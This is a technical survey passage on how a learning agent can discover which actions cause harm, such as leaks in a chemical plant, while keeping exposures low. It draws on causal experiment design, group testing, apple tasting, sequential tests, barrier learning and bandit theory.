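Kocaoglu and colleagues assign a cost to each variable and add up the costs of all interventions. They had in mind costs such as the difficulty of forcing a random group of people to smoke, but the cost could also be the number of leaks an agent expects from setting the variable. They assume that the agent already knows from passive data which pairs of variables have an arrow between them, but not the arrow's direction, and that it chooses all its experiments in advance. To be certain of a direction, the agent must set the variable at one end of the arrow in an experiment that doesn't set the other. It can therefore leave a group of variables alone if no arrow joins any two of them. Kocaoglu and colleagues prove that,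 if the number of experiments doesn't matter, the plan with the lowest total cost leaves alone the such group with the highest total cost and sets every other variable exactly once.

The plan with the least expected harm sometimes includes setting the most dangerous variable. Suppose pressure has an arrow to or from coolant flow and another to or from the vent valve, but there is no arrow between coolant flow and the valve. Setting pressure causes 5 expected leaks, setting coolant flow causes 3, and setting the valve causes 4. An agent that leaves pressure alone has to set the other two, which causes 7 expected leaks, while setting only pressure causes 5.

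Lindgren, Kocaoglu and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Design for Cost-Aware Learning of Causal Graphs*, proved that finding the lowest-cost plan becomes NP-hard when the number of experiments is limited, even if every variable costs the same. This means that nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best plan. They also gave a fast method whose plans cost at most slightly more than twice the minimum. In Kocaoglu and colleagues' simulations, the cost of their plans rose only gradually as they allowed fewer experiments, and when the graphs had few arrows, it stayed low with as few as three experiments.

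These designs are much more useful when the agent has a rough idea of the danger beforehand, for example from the toxicity of a chemical, because otherwise the harm each action causes is part of what it is trying to learn. Adding up the harm from each setting is also a crude measure. Two settings may be safe separately and explosive together, or each may cause a leak on its own while a run with both still leaks only once.

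### Choosing experiments as results come in

The plans so far fix every experiment in advance. An agent that waits for each result can often stop sooner, but it may still take many more harmful actions than one that already has the right guess.

Suppose the passive data show that pressure has an arrow to or from each of the seven other variables, and that those seven have no arrows between them. If two of them drove pressure, the data would show it. So either pressure drives all seven, or one of the seven drives pressure, which in turn drives the other six. Setting pressure causes 8 leaks, and setting any other variable causes 1. If coolant flow is the driver, an agent that suspects this can confirm it with 1 leak by setting coolant flow and watching pressure respond. An agent with no such suspicion may have to set all seven other variables before it finds the driver, or else set pressure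 and cause 8 leaks.

The gap grows in proportion to the number of variables. Choo and Shiragur (2023) proved in *New metrics and search algorithms for weighted causal DAGs* that no algorithm can avoid this. For any search method, there is some graph on n variables where the total weight of the experiments is on the order of n times the weight needed to confirm a correct guess. When all variables have the same weight, as in Choo and colleagues' earlier work, the gap is only of order log n.

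A simple rule already achieves the order-n guarantee. The agent sets variables one at a time, starting with those that cause the fewest leaks, until it knows the whole graph. Suppose the last variable it sets causes 5 leaks. The earlier variables together weren't enough to identify the graph, so even someone who had guessed the graph correctly would have to set at least one variable that causes 5 or more leaks to confirm the guess. The agent has set at most n variables, each causing at most 5 leaks, so it has caused at most n times as many leaks as confirming the guess would.

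Choo and Shiragur argue that a perfect guess is an unfair standard. They instead compare the cost of the search with the cost of confirming whichever graph in the Markov equivalence class has the highest confirmation cost. In the example with pressure in the middle, that is the graph where pressure drives all the other variables, which costs 7 to confirm. The agent that sets seven low-cost variables therefore meets their standard.

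By this standard, their own algorithm costs at most on the order of log² n times the benchmark. Like the earlier algorithm for equal costs, it repeatedly breaks the graph up at a clique, but it sets every variable in the clique except the one with the highest cost. Some pieces of the graph may still be connected through that variable. The agent then finds the highest-cost clique among the variable's neighbors in each piece and adds up the costs of these cliques. If the variable's own cost is no more than that total, the agent sets it. Otherwise, the agent searches each piece for its earliest cause, which usually lets it avoid setting the variable. Breaking up the graph takes about log n rounds, and the search within each round adds another factor of log n.

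A variant minimizes a weighted sum of the total cost and the number of experiments. For the plant, the weights would reflect how many extra experiments the operators would accept to avoid one leak.

### Learning about a variable without setting it

Sometimes the agent can learn what a dangerous variable does by experimenting on a different one. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments*, give the example of researchers who want to know how cholesterol affects heart disease. They can't set a person's cholesterol directly, and ordinary records mislead them, because unmeasured factors influence both what people eat and whether they fall ill. But they can assign diets at random. If diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol, and no hidden common cause joins cholesterol directly to heart disease, then

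P(disease | do(cholesterol = x)) = P(disease | cholesterol = x, do(diet = z)).

The researchers put people on diet z, pick out those whose cholesterol ends up at x, and find the share who develop heart disease. That share is the same as if they had set everyone's cholesterol to x.

Bareinboim and Pearl also give the exact condition under which experiments on other variables are enough for an agent that already knows the graph, including where the hidden common causes are. Either passive data are enough on their own, or the agent can experiment on a set of variables that meets two requirements. First, these variables must influence the outcome only through the dangerous variable. Second, passive data would have to be enough if nothing influenced the variables in the set, as is the case when the agent sets them. The second requirement fails if a hidden common cause directly affects both the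 dangerous variable and an outcome that the dangerous variable also directly affects. If the impurity in the plant both raised the pressure and corroded the seals, an agent that experimented only on coolant flow could not measure how much pressure itself contributes to leaks.

Akbari, Etesami and Kiyavash (2022), in *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification*, look for the lowest-cost set of experiments that will reveal one chosen effect. They too start from a known graph with hidden common causes, and they assign an infinite cost to any variable that the agent must not manipulate. Finding the lowest-cost set is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing a cost closer to the minimum than a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of variables. Still, an agent that needs to know only whether pressure causes leaks can often use experiments with a much lower total cost than an agent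 that needs to know every effect in the plant.

Experimenting on a different variable reduces interventions on the dangerous one, but does not necessarily reduce harm. In principle, researchers could keep everyone on a single diet, but Bareinboim and Pearl note that in practice they will need several diets to get enough people at each level of cholesterol. Similarly, the agent at the plant needs runs at 9 bar to learn what happens at that pressure. If the formula holds, these runs are as likely to leak when the coolant flow raises the pressure as when the agent sets the pressure directly. The agent avoids causing extra harm only if those high-pressure runs would have happened anyway.

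### When one action is evidence about another

Suppose each of an agent's possible actions either always causes harm or never does, and the result of one action is not evidence about any other. The agent must try every harmful action to establish which ones are harmful. If it skips one, its observations are equally consistent with that action being safe. The only exception is an agent that knows beforehand how many actions are harmful, because it can sometimes identify the last few by elimination.

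Trying actions in groups doesn't get around this. In *Constraining the Number of Positive Responses*, De Bonis (2016) studied how to check sealed radioactive sources for leaks. Safety staff can wipe a single source and test the swab, or wipe the storage drawer to test all the sources in it at once. A contaminated swab exposes the staff to radiation, so they want few positive tests as well as few tests. De Bonis proves that if up to d sources may be leaking, any method must allow for at least d positive tests. This is because a positive test can single out a leaking source only if no other source in the group leaks. If d sources leak and fewer than d tests are positive, at least one of them was never the only leaking source in a tested group, so every result would have been the same if it had been intact.

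Testing the sources individually reaches this minimum but takes the most tests. De Bonis's alternative tests the sources in groups, discards the groups that test negative, and divides the rest into smaller groups for the next stage. With 1,000 sources of which at most one leaks, individual testing takes 1,000 tests and produces at most one positive. Two stages, with groups of 32 followed by single sources, take at most 64 tests and produce up to two positives. Three stages, with groups of 100, 10 and 1, take at most 30 tests and produce up to three positives. As the number of tests falls, staff may handle a contaminated swab more times.

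The trade is even clearer when the actions have an order. Suppose the plant can run at 100 pressure levels, and that above some unknown limit it leaks every time. A leak at level 41 then shows that levels 42 to 100 are harmful too, and a clean run at level 40 shows that levels 1 to 39 are safe. One harmful trial can therefore be enough to classify every level, whereas without the order the agent would have to try all 60 harmful levels.

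This is the egg-drop problem, a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Boardman (2004), in *The Egg-Drop Numbers*, solved it for any number of eggs. The number of eggs is the number of harms the agent can afford, and an egg that survives is as strong as before, just as a clean run must not weaken the plant's seals. With n trials and at most h harms, the agent can find the limit among

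C(n,1) + C(n,2) + … + C(n,h)

levels, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n.

To see why, write down the result of each trial as "leak" or "no leak". A record of n trials with exactly i leaks can take C(n,i) different forms. Adding these up from i = 0 to h gives the largest number of possibilities that the agent can tell apart. One of them is that no level leaks at all, and each of the others corresponds to a different lowest level that leaks, so subtracting one gives the formula. For 100 levels the numbers are:

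| Harms allowed | Trials needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5, 6 or 7 | 7 |

An agent allowed only one leak has to start at the bottom and go up one level at a time. If it is allowed two, it can try level 14 first, then levels 27, 39, 50 and so on, making each jump one level shorter than the last. After the first leak, it goes back to the highest level known to be safe and climbs one level at a time. Because the jumps shrink, it never needs more than 14 trials, wherever the limit is. Bisection, which always tries the middle of the remaining range, takes at most seven trials, but nearly all of them cause leaks if the limit is very low.

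Allowing a second leak saves 86 trials, allowing a third saves five more, and allowing more than five saves no further trials. An agent that must avoid all harm can't locate the limit, although it may not need to if a low pressure is good enough.

### When every case is new

So far the agent has been able to repeat an action or return to a level it tried before, but often it can't. Suppose each batch of raw material arriving at the plant is different. The agent sees a batch's chemical profile and decides whether to process it or throw it away. If it processes a bad batch, the plant leaks. If it throws away a good one, it loses the product and never finds out the batch was good.

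*Apple tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) introduced a problem in which a learner can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. The learner makes a mistake whenever it tastes a bad apple or rejects a good one, but only tasting a bad apple is an exposure. The learner assumes that a fixed rule determines which apples are good, and it knows a set of rules that includes the right one.

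Take a method that would make at most M₊ mistaken tastings and M₋ mistaken rejections if someone always told it the truth afterward. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long showed how to turn it into an apple taster that makes on average at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

mistakes over T apples. The second term comes from having to check rejections. Suppose the learner usually follows the method's advice, but tastes each apple that the method would reject with a small probability p. This adds at most pT bad tastings. Each time the method is wrong to reject a kind of apple, the learner will throw away about 1/p good ones before it notices, for a total of about M₋/p. Choosing p = √(M₋/T) makes the two amounts equal, and their sum is 2√(T × M₋).

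An agent that cares more about leaks than about wasted material should choose a smaller p. With 10,000 batches and M₋ = 1, a p of 1/100 limits the checks to 100 exposures and the waste to 100 good batches. A p of 1/1,000 lowers the limit on exposures to 10 but raises the limit on wasted batches to 1,000. The product of the two limits is always T × M₋, so the agent can't reduce one without raising the other, at least with this method. The M₊ exposures are additional and don't depend on p.

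How fast mistakes build up depends on the set of possible rules. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Apple Tasting* that the worst-case number of mistakes over T rounds must stay below a constant, grow like √T, or grow like T. With full feedback, √T growth is impossible.

Raman and colleagues compare two cases in which the plant has an unlimited number of suppliers. In the first, exactly one supplier sends bad material, so the agent can accept everything until the first leak and then drop that supplier, making only one mistake. The second case, in which exactly one supplier sends good material, is much harder. If 100 suppliers each send 100 batches in turn, trying each new supplier once leads to about 100 exposures, but ignoring a supplier risks ignoring the good one and wasting 100 batches. Raman and colleagues use this dilemma to prove that the number of mistakes must grow like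 √T.

The agent doesn't need to choose at random which batches to check. Chase and Mehalel (2025) showed in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that whenever a randomized learner can keep its mistakes growing more slowly than T, a learner that makes no random choices can too. For some sets of rules, the non-random learner makes about √(log T) times as many mistakes.

Choosing the order of the cases can help more. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, studied a learner that sees all n cases at the start and decides which to deal with first, as an employer might do with a stack of job applications. They found four possibilities: mistakes stay below a constant, grow without limit but no faster than log n, grow roughly like √n, or grow like n. For the plant with a single good supplier, mistakes still grow roughly like √n, because no order reveals which supplier is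 good.

An agent learning a pressure limit can make far fewer mistakes if it chooses the order of the batches. Suppose each batch requires a different pressure, anywhere on a continuous scale, and the plant leaks above an unknown limit. If the batches arrive in the worst possible order, each one can fall in the range where the agent is still unsure, and its mistakes grow in proportion to T, by Raman and colleagues' theorem. If the agent can choose the order, it starts with the batch that needs the lowest pressure, works upward, and stops at the first leak, having made one mistake.

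## How often must an action be tried if it causes harm only sometimes?

On the pressure scale, every trial above the limit caused a leak, so one trial was enough to show that a level was too high. Most dangerous actions cause harm less consistently. Opening the vent valve, for example, causes a leak only once in 100 uses. If the operators tolerate an occasional leak, a single leak doesn't show that an action causes leaks more often than they allow. The agent has to repeat the action to find out, and if the action is harmful, each repeat risks another leak.

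Castellano and colleagues worked out how many exposures this takes. In their model, an action's harm rate, μₐ, does not depend on earlier uses, and the agent sees immediately whether harm occurred. It knows the accepted limit on harm rates, μ, but not the rate of any action.

### When no risk is acceptable

If the limit is zero, the agent should drop an action the first time it causes harm. It then never drops a harmless action, and each harmful action causes harm at most once. The agent uses a harmful action 1/μₐ times on average before dropping it, so the expected number of exposures is at most the sum of 1/μₐ over the harmful actions.

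Three actions that cause harm once in 2, once in 10 and once in 100 uses take an average of 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 exposures to identify, with three harm events. The action that causes harm least often accounts for 100 of the exposures but only one of the harm events. An agent that never drops a harmless action can't identify all three in fewer exposures on average, because until an action causes harm, its record is the same as a harmless action's.

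Finding all the harmful actions takes much longer than 112 rounds, since the agent also spends time on harmless ones. Suppose it picks at random among its remaining actions. With K actions, of which M are harmful with rates of at least μ_low, the expected time is at most

(1/μ_low) × [M + (K − M)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)].

(The published theorem replaces the sum with log(M + 1), which is slightly too small.) For 100 actions, three of which each cause harm at least 1% of the time, this comes to about 18,000 rounds, with at most 300 exposures on average.

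The rule works only if some actions never cause harm. In a plant where even the safest setting causes a leak once in a million runs, the agent will eventually stop using every setting.

### When some risk is acceptable

Now let the accepted limit be 10%. An action that causes harm on 3% of uses is acceptable, but sooner or later it will cause harm, so the agent needs a way to tell bad luck from a bad action. Castellano and colleagues use a version of the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. The agent chooses a margin ε and asks, after every use, how much better the action's record fits a harm rate of μ than a rate of μ − ε. It keeps a score for each action, starting at zero:

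- After a harm event, it adds log(μ/(μ − ε)).
- After a clean use, it subtracts log((1 − μ + ε)/(1 − μ)).
- If the score reaches log(1/α), it drops the action for good.

All logarithms are natural. The agent accepts a chance α of wrongly dropping an action whose harm rate is μ − ε or less.

With μ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05, each harm event adds 0.693 to a running total and each clean use subtracts 0.054. The agent drops the action when the total reaches 2.996. Five harm events in the first 13 uses are enough to reach it, as are eight in the first 50 or twelve in the first 100.

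Setting the threshold at log(1/α) protects good actions. A record that reaches this threshold is at least 20 times as probable at a harm rate of 10% as at 5%. The total probability of all such records is at most 1 at the 10% rate, so it is at most 1/20 at the 5% rate and even lower at rates below 5%.

Harmful actions can't escape, because their scores drift upward. A use of an action with a 10% harm rate adds 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054 ≈ 0.0207 on average. This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two rates, a measure of how much evidence one use provides:

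kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

At 0.0207 per use, the score needs about 145 uses to reach 2.996. Castellano and colleagues give the expected number of uses per harmful action as at most

1 + log(1/α)/kl(μ, μ − ε),

which is about 146, with about 15 harm events among them.

The extra 1 in this formula is meant to cover the last use, when the score may jump past the line, but it isn't quite enough. The proof assumes the last use adds the average amount, 0.0207, but the agent only drops an action right after a harm event, which adds 0.693. Allowing for this gives an upper bound of (log(1/α) + log(μ/(μ − ε)))/kl(μ, μ − ε), or about 179 uses. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) use the same correction in an example in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*. They also prove that no test with the same guarantees can average fewer than log(1/α)/kl(μ, μ − ε) uses. The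 true average is therefore between 145 and 179, and the best possible test could save only a few harm events.

Actions far above the limit go much faster:

| Harm rate of the action | Average uses before the agent drops it | Average harm events |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 145–179 | 15–18 |
| 20% | 31–39 | 6–8 |
| 50% | 9–12 | 5–6 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 |

The agent therefore causes about three times as many harm events before dropping an action that is barely over the limit as it does before dropping one that causes harm every time.

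*Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), an earlier version of this work, simulated 1,000 actions with harm rates spread evenly between 0 and 20%. The total number of exposures rose until the agent had dropped every harmful action, then stayed flat. The formula limits only the average number of uses per harmful action, which is 112 when α is 10%. The agent dropped most harmful actions sooner than that but kept a few much longer.

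### What the agent gives up

The three settings, μ, ε and α, determine how much harm the agent does and how many good actions it loses. These are the averages for an action whose harm rate is exactly at the limit:

| Limit μ | Margin ε | Error α | Uses | Harm events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 145–179 | 15–18 |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 223–257 | 22–26 |
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 1,183–1,271 | 118–127 |
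| 10% | 9% | 5% | 21–37 | 2–4 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 5% | 15,500–19,100 | 16–19 |

If α is lower, the agent wrongly drops fewer good actions but causes more harm. Among 1,000 actions with a 5% harm rate, it will wrongly drop up to 50 on average if α is 5%, and up to 10 if α is 1%. The extra harm is modest because the amount of harm depends on α only through its logarithm.

The margin has a larger effect on harm. Narrowing it from 5 percentage points to 2 multiplies the harm by about seven. But acceptable actions inside the margin aren't protected from being dropped. With a 5-point margin, the score tends to rise for any action with a harm rate above about 7.2%, so the agent will eventually drop an action with an 8% rate even though 8% is acceptable. If the margin is as wide as the limit, the agent drops an action after one harm event, as it would under the rule for zero risk.

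Without any margin, an agent must drop every action with a harm rate over 10% and usually keep one at exactly 10%. Agrawal and colleagues' bound implies that the agent needs at least 5,500 uses on average to drop an action with an 11% harm rate, and about 540,000 to drop one with a 10.1% rate. With the 5-point margin, it drops the 10.1% action after 140 to 172 uses. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that the number of uses must grow slightly faster than this bound as harm rates approach the limit.

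The bottom row of the table shows the chemical plant, with its limit of one leak in 1,000 runs. Harm there is 100 times rarer than in the top row, and the agent needs about 100 times as many uses, but the number of harm events hardly changes. That number depends on the ratio between the limit and the rate the agent wants to protect. The total can still be large. If 100 of the plant's 6,560 possible interventions leak at just over the limit, the agent will cause at least 1,500 leaks on average before it drops them all.

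The test is also *one-sided*, which means that the agent never declares an action safe. If it stopped monitoring actions that passed a trial period, there would be a small chance that a harmful one had passed, and the agent might go on using it forever. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) makes this point about agents that look for a good-enough action. Once such an agent stops testing and settles on an action, its expected loss grows in proportion to time, however small the chance that it chose wrongly. Continued monitoring requires no extra trials if the agent is using the action anyway.

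### Why finding the best action takes longer

An agent that wants the best action can't stop after a fixed number of bad choices. Lai and Robbins proved this in 1985 for any agent that does reasonably well in every problem it might face, meaning that its regret always grows more slowly than any power of the number of rounds T. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) gives their result in this form:

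E[Nᵢ(T)] ≥ (1/Dᵢ + o(1)) log T.

Here Nᵢ(T) is the number of times the agent has chosen a worse action *i*, Dᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reward distributions of that action and the best one, and o(1) is a term that vanishes as T grows. If the best action causes harm on 5% of uses and the next on 10%, then Dᵢ is 0.0207 again. The agent has to use the worse action roughly 670 times in a million rounds and 1,000 times in a billion, and it can never permanently stop using it.

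To see why, suppose the agent stops using the worse action after n tries. The proof in *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) compares the real problem with a nearly identical one where the abandoned action is the best, with a harm rate just under 5%. In that second problem, the same n results would occur with a probability of roughly e^(−nD). An agent that gave up after seeing them would lose a little in almost every remaining round, so its expected loss would be proportional to T × e^(−nD). To keep this loss from growing with T, n must be about (log T)/D.

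This is the same formula as the one for harmful actions, with α set to 1/T. An agent looking for the best action can't accept a fixed 5% chance of discarding it, because the loss from that mistake keeps growing, so α must shrink as T grows. An agent that only has to avoid harm can leave α at 5%, because discarding a good action causes no harm. Castellano and colleagues call safety the easier problem, and much of the reason is that the good actions the agent discards aren't counted.

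An agent with a known standard to compare against doesn't always have to discard good actions. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) studies an agent with two actions that knows the best average reward and the gap Δ between the two averages, but not which action is which. The agent stays with the leading action as long as that action's observed average is above the midpoint between the two known averages, and otherwise tries both. Its regret never exceeds Δ + 16/Δ, however long it continues. It doesn't need to keep checking the alternative, because a bad action's observed average will eventually fall below the midpoint.

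An agent that knows the gap Δ between the actions' averages, but not the best average itself, has no known value to compare its results with. In Bubeck and colleagues' example, one action always pays exactly 0, and the other pays either Δ more or Δ less on average. The agent learns nothing about the second action by using the first, so it has to keep going back to the second, and in at least one of the two cases its regret grows like log T.

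An accepted limit on harm is a standard of this kind, but it keeps the total loss bounded only if harm rates stay the same. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and Xie, 2026) studies agents that lose nothing when they use an action that meets a known threshold, and otherwise lose the amount by which the action falls short. If rates never change and some action beats the threshold, the total loss can stay below a constant. If rates change even once, at a time the agent doesn't know, the worst-case loss grows like log T again. With L ≥ 2 stable periods, it grows like L log T.

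This is partly because an agent that is quick to suspect a change will often abandon a good action for no reason and try bad ones. To avoid doing so over T rounds, the agent has to wait for stronger evidence as T increases, and while it waits it keeps using the action, even if the action has become harmful.

Zhang and colleagues find an exception. The loss stays constant if one action always meets the threshold and no action that meets it ever stops doing so. The second condition usually fails in a chemical plant, where actions get worse as seals wear out.

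### When harm comes later

So far the agent has seen harm immediately and known which action caused it. But an action can also start a chain of events that ends in a leak several steps later. Suppose turning up the steam can overheat the plant, overheating can soften a seal, and a softened seal can leak whatever the agent does next. Turning up the steam then never causes a leak in the same step.

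Castellano and colleagues model this as a *Markov decision process*, where the current state and the agent's action together fix the probabilities of what happens next. They return to the rule that no risk is acceptable and count a state–action pair as harmful if no later choices could rule out damage completely. Their method, *barrier learning*, keeps a value B(s, a) for every state s and action a, starting at zero, and updates it after each step:

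B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the next state, and d is 1 if damage occurred and 0 otherwise. Damage adds log 0, which is minus infinity. Arriving in a state where every action already has a value of minus infinity also adds minus infinity. The agent never again uses a state-action pair with that value.

Suppose the plant has three states (normal, overheated, softened seal) and three actions in each. The agent first learns from three leaks that all three actions are harmful when the seal is soft. It can then rule out an action in the overheated state as soon as it sees that action soften the seal. Once it has ruled out all three, it can rule out turning up the steam after seeing that this overheats the plant. It has then identified seven harmful state-action pairs from three leaks. *Assured RL* (2020) explains that warnings spread backward in this way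 until the agent can recognize an unsafe state many steps before any damage.

The number of backward steps is the *lag*, L, which is 2 in this plant. Let n be the number of state–action pairs and ρ the smallest probability of any outcome that can happen at all. The expected number of trials before the agent has found every harmful pair is at most

(L + 1) × (n/ρ) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n).

(The logarithm in the published version, log(n + 1), is again slightly too small.) With nine pairs, a lag of 2 and a ρ of 10%, the formula gives about 760 trials. A tighter version in the paper's appendix gives 495. Either number is also an upper limit on the expected exposures, since there can't be more exposures than trials. The lag matters because the agent learns nothing from trials in the overheated state until it has learned enough about soft seals.

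The bound's dependence on ρ is a serious limitation. If one transition on the way to a leak has a probability of one in a million, the bound is in the millions even for this tiny plant.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can start each trial in any state, try any action it hasn't ruled out, and observe one step. That's easy in a simulator and sometimes possible on a test rig. In a working plant, the agent can study overheating only by overheating the plant, which is itself an exposure, and it then has to continue from the resulting state. If every action in that state is harmful, ruling them all out doesn't help, and some damage may be permanent.

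Castellano and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a small square room with an obstacle. They divided its positions, headings and actions into 28,224 combinations and trained it for two million episodes, each starting at a random point and ending at a collision or after 100 steps. They then taught it to reach a goal while avoiding the actions it had ruled out. It reached the goal in all 100 test runs at every stage of this second round of training, while an ordinary learner reached it in only 49 after 50,000 episodes. The comparison does not count any collisions the first robot had during its first two million episodes.

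The method can also allow a fixed number of harm events per run. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), the agent's state includes how many more harm events it is allowed, so an action may be safe when two remain but unsafe when none do. The agent doesn't have to learn each case from scratch, because an action that is unsafe with a given allowance is also unsafe with a smaller one.

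### When harm is rare

Someone approving a process before it goes into service usually wants evidence that it is safe, which the one-sided test never provides. The simplest such evidence is a long record of use without harm. If an action has harm rate p, the chance of no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% when p is more than about 3/n, because ln 20 ≈ 3. So after n uses without harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n.

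For the plant's limit of one leak in 1,000 runs, the agent needs about 3,000 runs without a leak. Even an action that leaks once in 2,000 runs, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing this test. To have a 95% chance, an action would have to leak no more than about once in 58,000 runs.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, did this kind of calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013 there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the 3/n rule, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to drive that far.

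That is the favorable case. If the cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers, about three people will die on average over those 275 million miles. Estimating such a death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, would require about 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would be expected to die. Kalra and Paddock found that, depending on the question, the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken the test fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. They concluded that test driving alone can't show that the cars are safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries.

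A post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a mailing list for safety engineers objects that this treats the car as a complete unknown. Nobody builds such a car without many precautions, so the better question is how much a clean record adds to the confidence engineers already have. For example, suppose a process either never leaks or leaks once in 1,000 runs. Engineers who start 50% sure that it never leaks need about 4,600 clean runs to become 99% sure, while engineers who start 90% sure need about 2,400. The post agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the starting confidence. Engineers also need a good reason, independent of the clean runs, for their starting confidence.

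Medical researchers face similar limits when they test a new cancer drug on people for the first time. In these *phase I* trials, they look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate, often using a rule called 3+3. Doctors give a low dose to three patients. If none has a severe reaction, they move up to the next dose. If one does, they try the same dose on three more patients, and move up only if none of those has a severe reaction. If two or more patients react severely at the same dose, the trial stops and the next lower dose becomes the recommended one.

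In this basic form, the trial can cause at most one severe reaction at each dose it moves past and four at the dose where it stops, or nine in total with six doses. It needs so few partly because doctors assume that higher doses are more dangerous, as with the pressure levels. By comparison, a sequential test with a limit of one third, a margin of one sixth and an α of 5% would need at least 36 patients and 12 severe reactions on average to reject a single dose at the limit.

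The 3+3 rule is less accurate because it tests each dose on so few patients. A dose that causes severe reactions in 10% of patients stops the trial 9% of the time, and one that causes them in 50% passes 17% of the time. A dose that causes them in 30% passes about half the time.

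## Must an agent know what causes harm in order to avoid it?

A phase I trial produces a recommended dose without explaining why higher doses are toxic. Similarly, the agent in the chemical plant could find one setting that rarely leaks and stay there, without ever learning which variables cause leaks at other settings. If this works, many of the exposures in the previous sections teach the agent things it doesn't need to know. Whether it works depends largely on whether the plant stays the same.

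### Safe actions that teach nothing

*Graph Learning is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2025) constructs problems in which the good actions differ from the informative ones. The agent seeks high reward, so a low reward can represent a harm such as a leak.

A plant version has eight on/off variables, which are all off unless something turns them on. Two are master switches, and when both are on, the other six come on too. The plant leaks on every run unless both variables in a particular pair, the protecting pair, are on. The agent can set two variables per run and knows everything except which of the 28 pairs is the protecting pair.

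Turning on both masters turns on everything, so the plant is safe whichever pair protects it, but the agent doesn't learn which pair that is. To check whether it is feed rate and acidity, the agent has to turn on those two alone. If the masters are in fact the protecting pair, this test causes a leak, as does the same test on each of the other 26 pairs. The agent would then cause 27 leaks to find out which pair matters, all of which it could have avoided by leaving the masters on.

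In the paper's version the rewards are noisy, so one test per pair isn't enough. The average reward is 1 when all k parents are on and 0 otherwise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The agent sets k variables at a time. Let δ be its probability of naming the wrong parents after T rounds, in whichever problem of this family makes that probability highest. The theorem has two parts:

- An agent that tries every k-variable action equally often can bring δ below C × e^(−cT), for some positive constants C and c.
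- Any policy that brings δ below C × e^(−cT^α) has regret that grows at least in proportion to T^α in some problem of the family.

With α = 1, the regret is linear, so the agent keeps causing harm at a steady rate for as long as it runs. In the plant, there are 112 ways to set two of the eight on/off variables, and if the masters are the protecting pair, only one of those settings is safe. If an agent tries all 112 equally often, it causes leaks on 111 of every 112 runs.

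The proof compares a plant where the masters are the protecting pair with one where some other pair is. The two plants give the same results for every action except turning on that other pair, so the agent can tell them apart only by turning it on. If the masters are the protecting pair, each time the agent does this is an exposure. It must do this at least 2 ln(1/(4δ)) times on average for each of the 27 other pairs, which adds up to at least about 174 exposures for a δ of 1% and about 671 for a δ of one in a million.

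These figures suggest that the two aims conflict less than Shahverdikondori and colleagues imply when they describe them as fundamentally at odds. Regret grows linearly only for an agent whose chance of error must keep shrinking exponentially. An agent that accepts a fixed 1% chance of error incurs a fixed amount of regret. The theorem also allows for an agent whose regret grows only like √T and whose error shrinks like e^(−c√T).

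The conflict also depends on the agent being able to set only k variables at a time. If the plant's agent could set three, it could keep both masters on and turn off one of the other six variables in each test. A leak would show that the variable belongs to the protecting pair, and no leak would rule it out. If the masters are the protecting pair, all six tests are safe. Otherwise, the agent causes at most two leaks before it identifies the pair.

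### What knowing the graph is worth

Suppose the agent knows how many parents the leak has, but not which variables they are. Let n be the number of variables, ℓ the number of values each can take, and m the number the agent can set at once, with m at least k. Shahverdikondori and colleagues prove that its worst-case regret is at least of order

√(T × max{(ℓ − 1)ᵏ C(n,k)/C(m,k), ℓᵏ}).

This holds even if the agent knows every arrow among the n variables. That graph doesn't show which variables are parents of the leak. An arrow also doesn't guarantee a strong influence, so the worst case for any graph includes plants whose process variables don't affect each other. If the reward then depends on one combination of k values, the agent can only find it by searching.

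The method that comes close to this bound picks enough actions at random that at least one of the best is almost certainly among them, then runs a standard bandit algorithm on only those actions. It doesn't try to learn any causes. Suppose two of the plant's eight variables matter, and just one of their four combinations is safe. A quarter of the 256 complete settings are then safe, so a random sample of 19 includes a safe one more than 99% of the time. If the unsafe settings leak on every run, an agent that tries complete settings at random causes about three leaks on average before it finds a safe one, and it never learns which two variables matter.

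When the agent can set all the variables at once, the method's worst-case regret is of order √(Tℓᵏ), apart from logarithmic factors. An agent that knew the parents from the start would have the same bound. In this example, though, the agent can also identify both parents with only two more leaks if it starts from a safe setting, changes one variable at a time, and sees which changes cause leaks.

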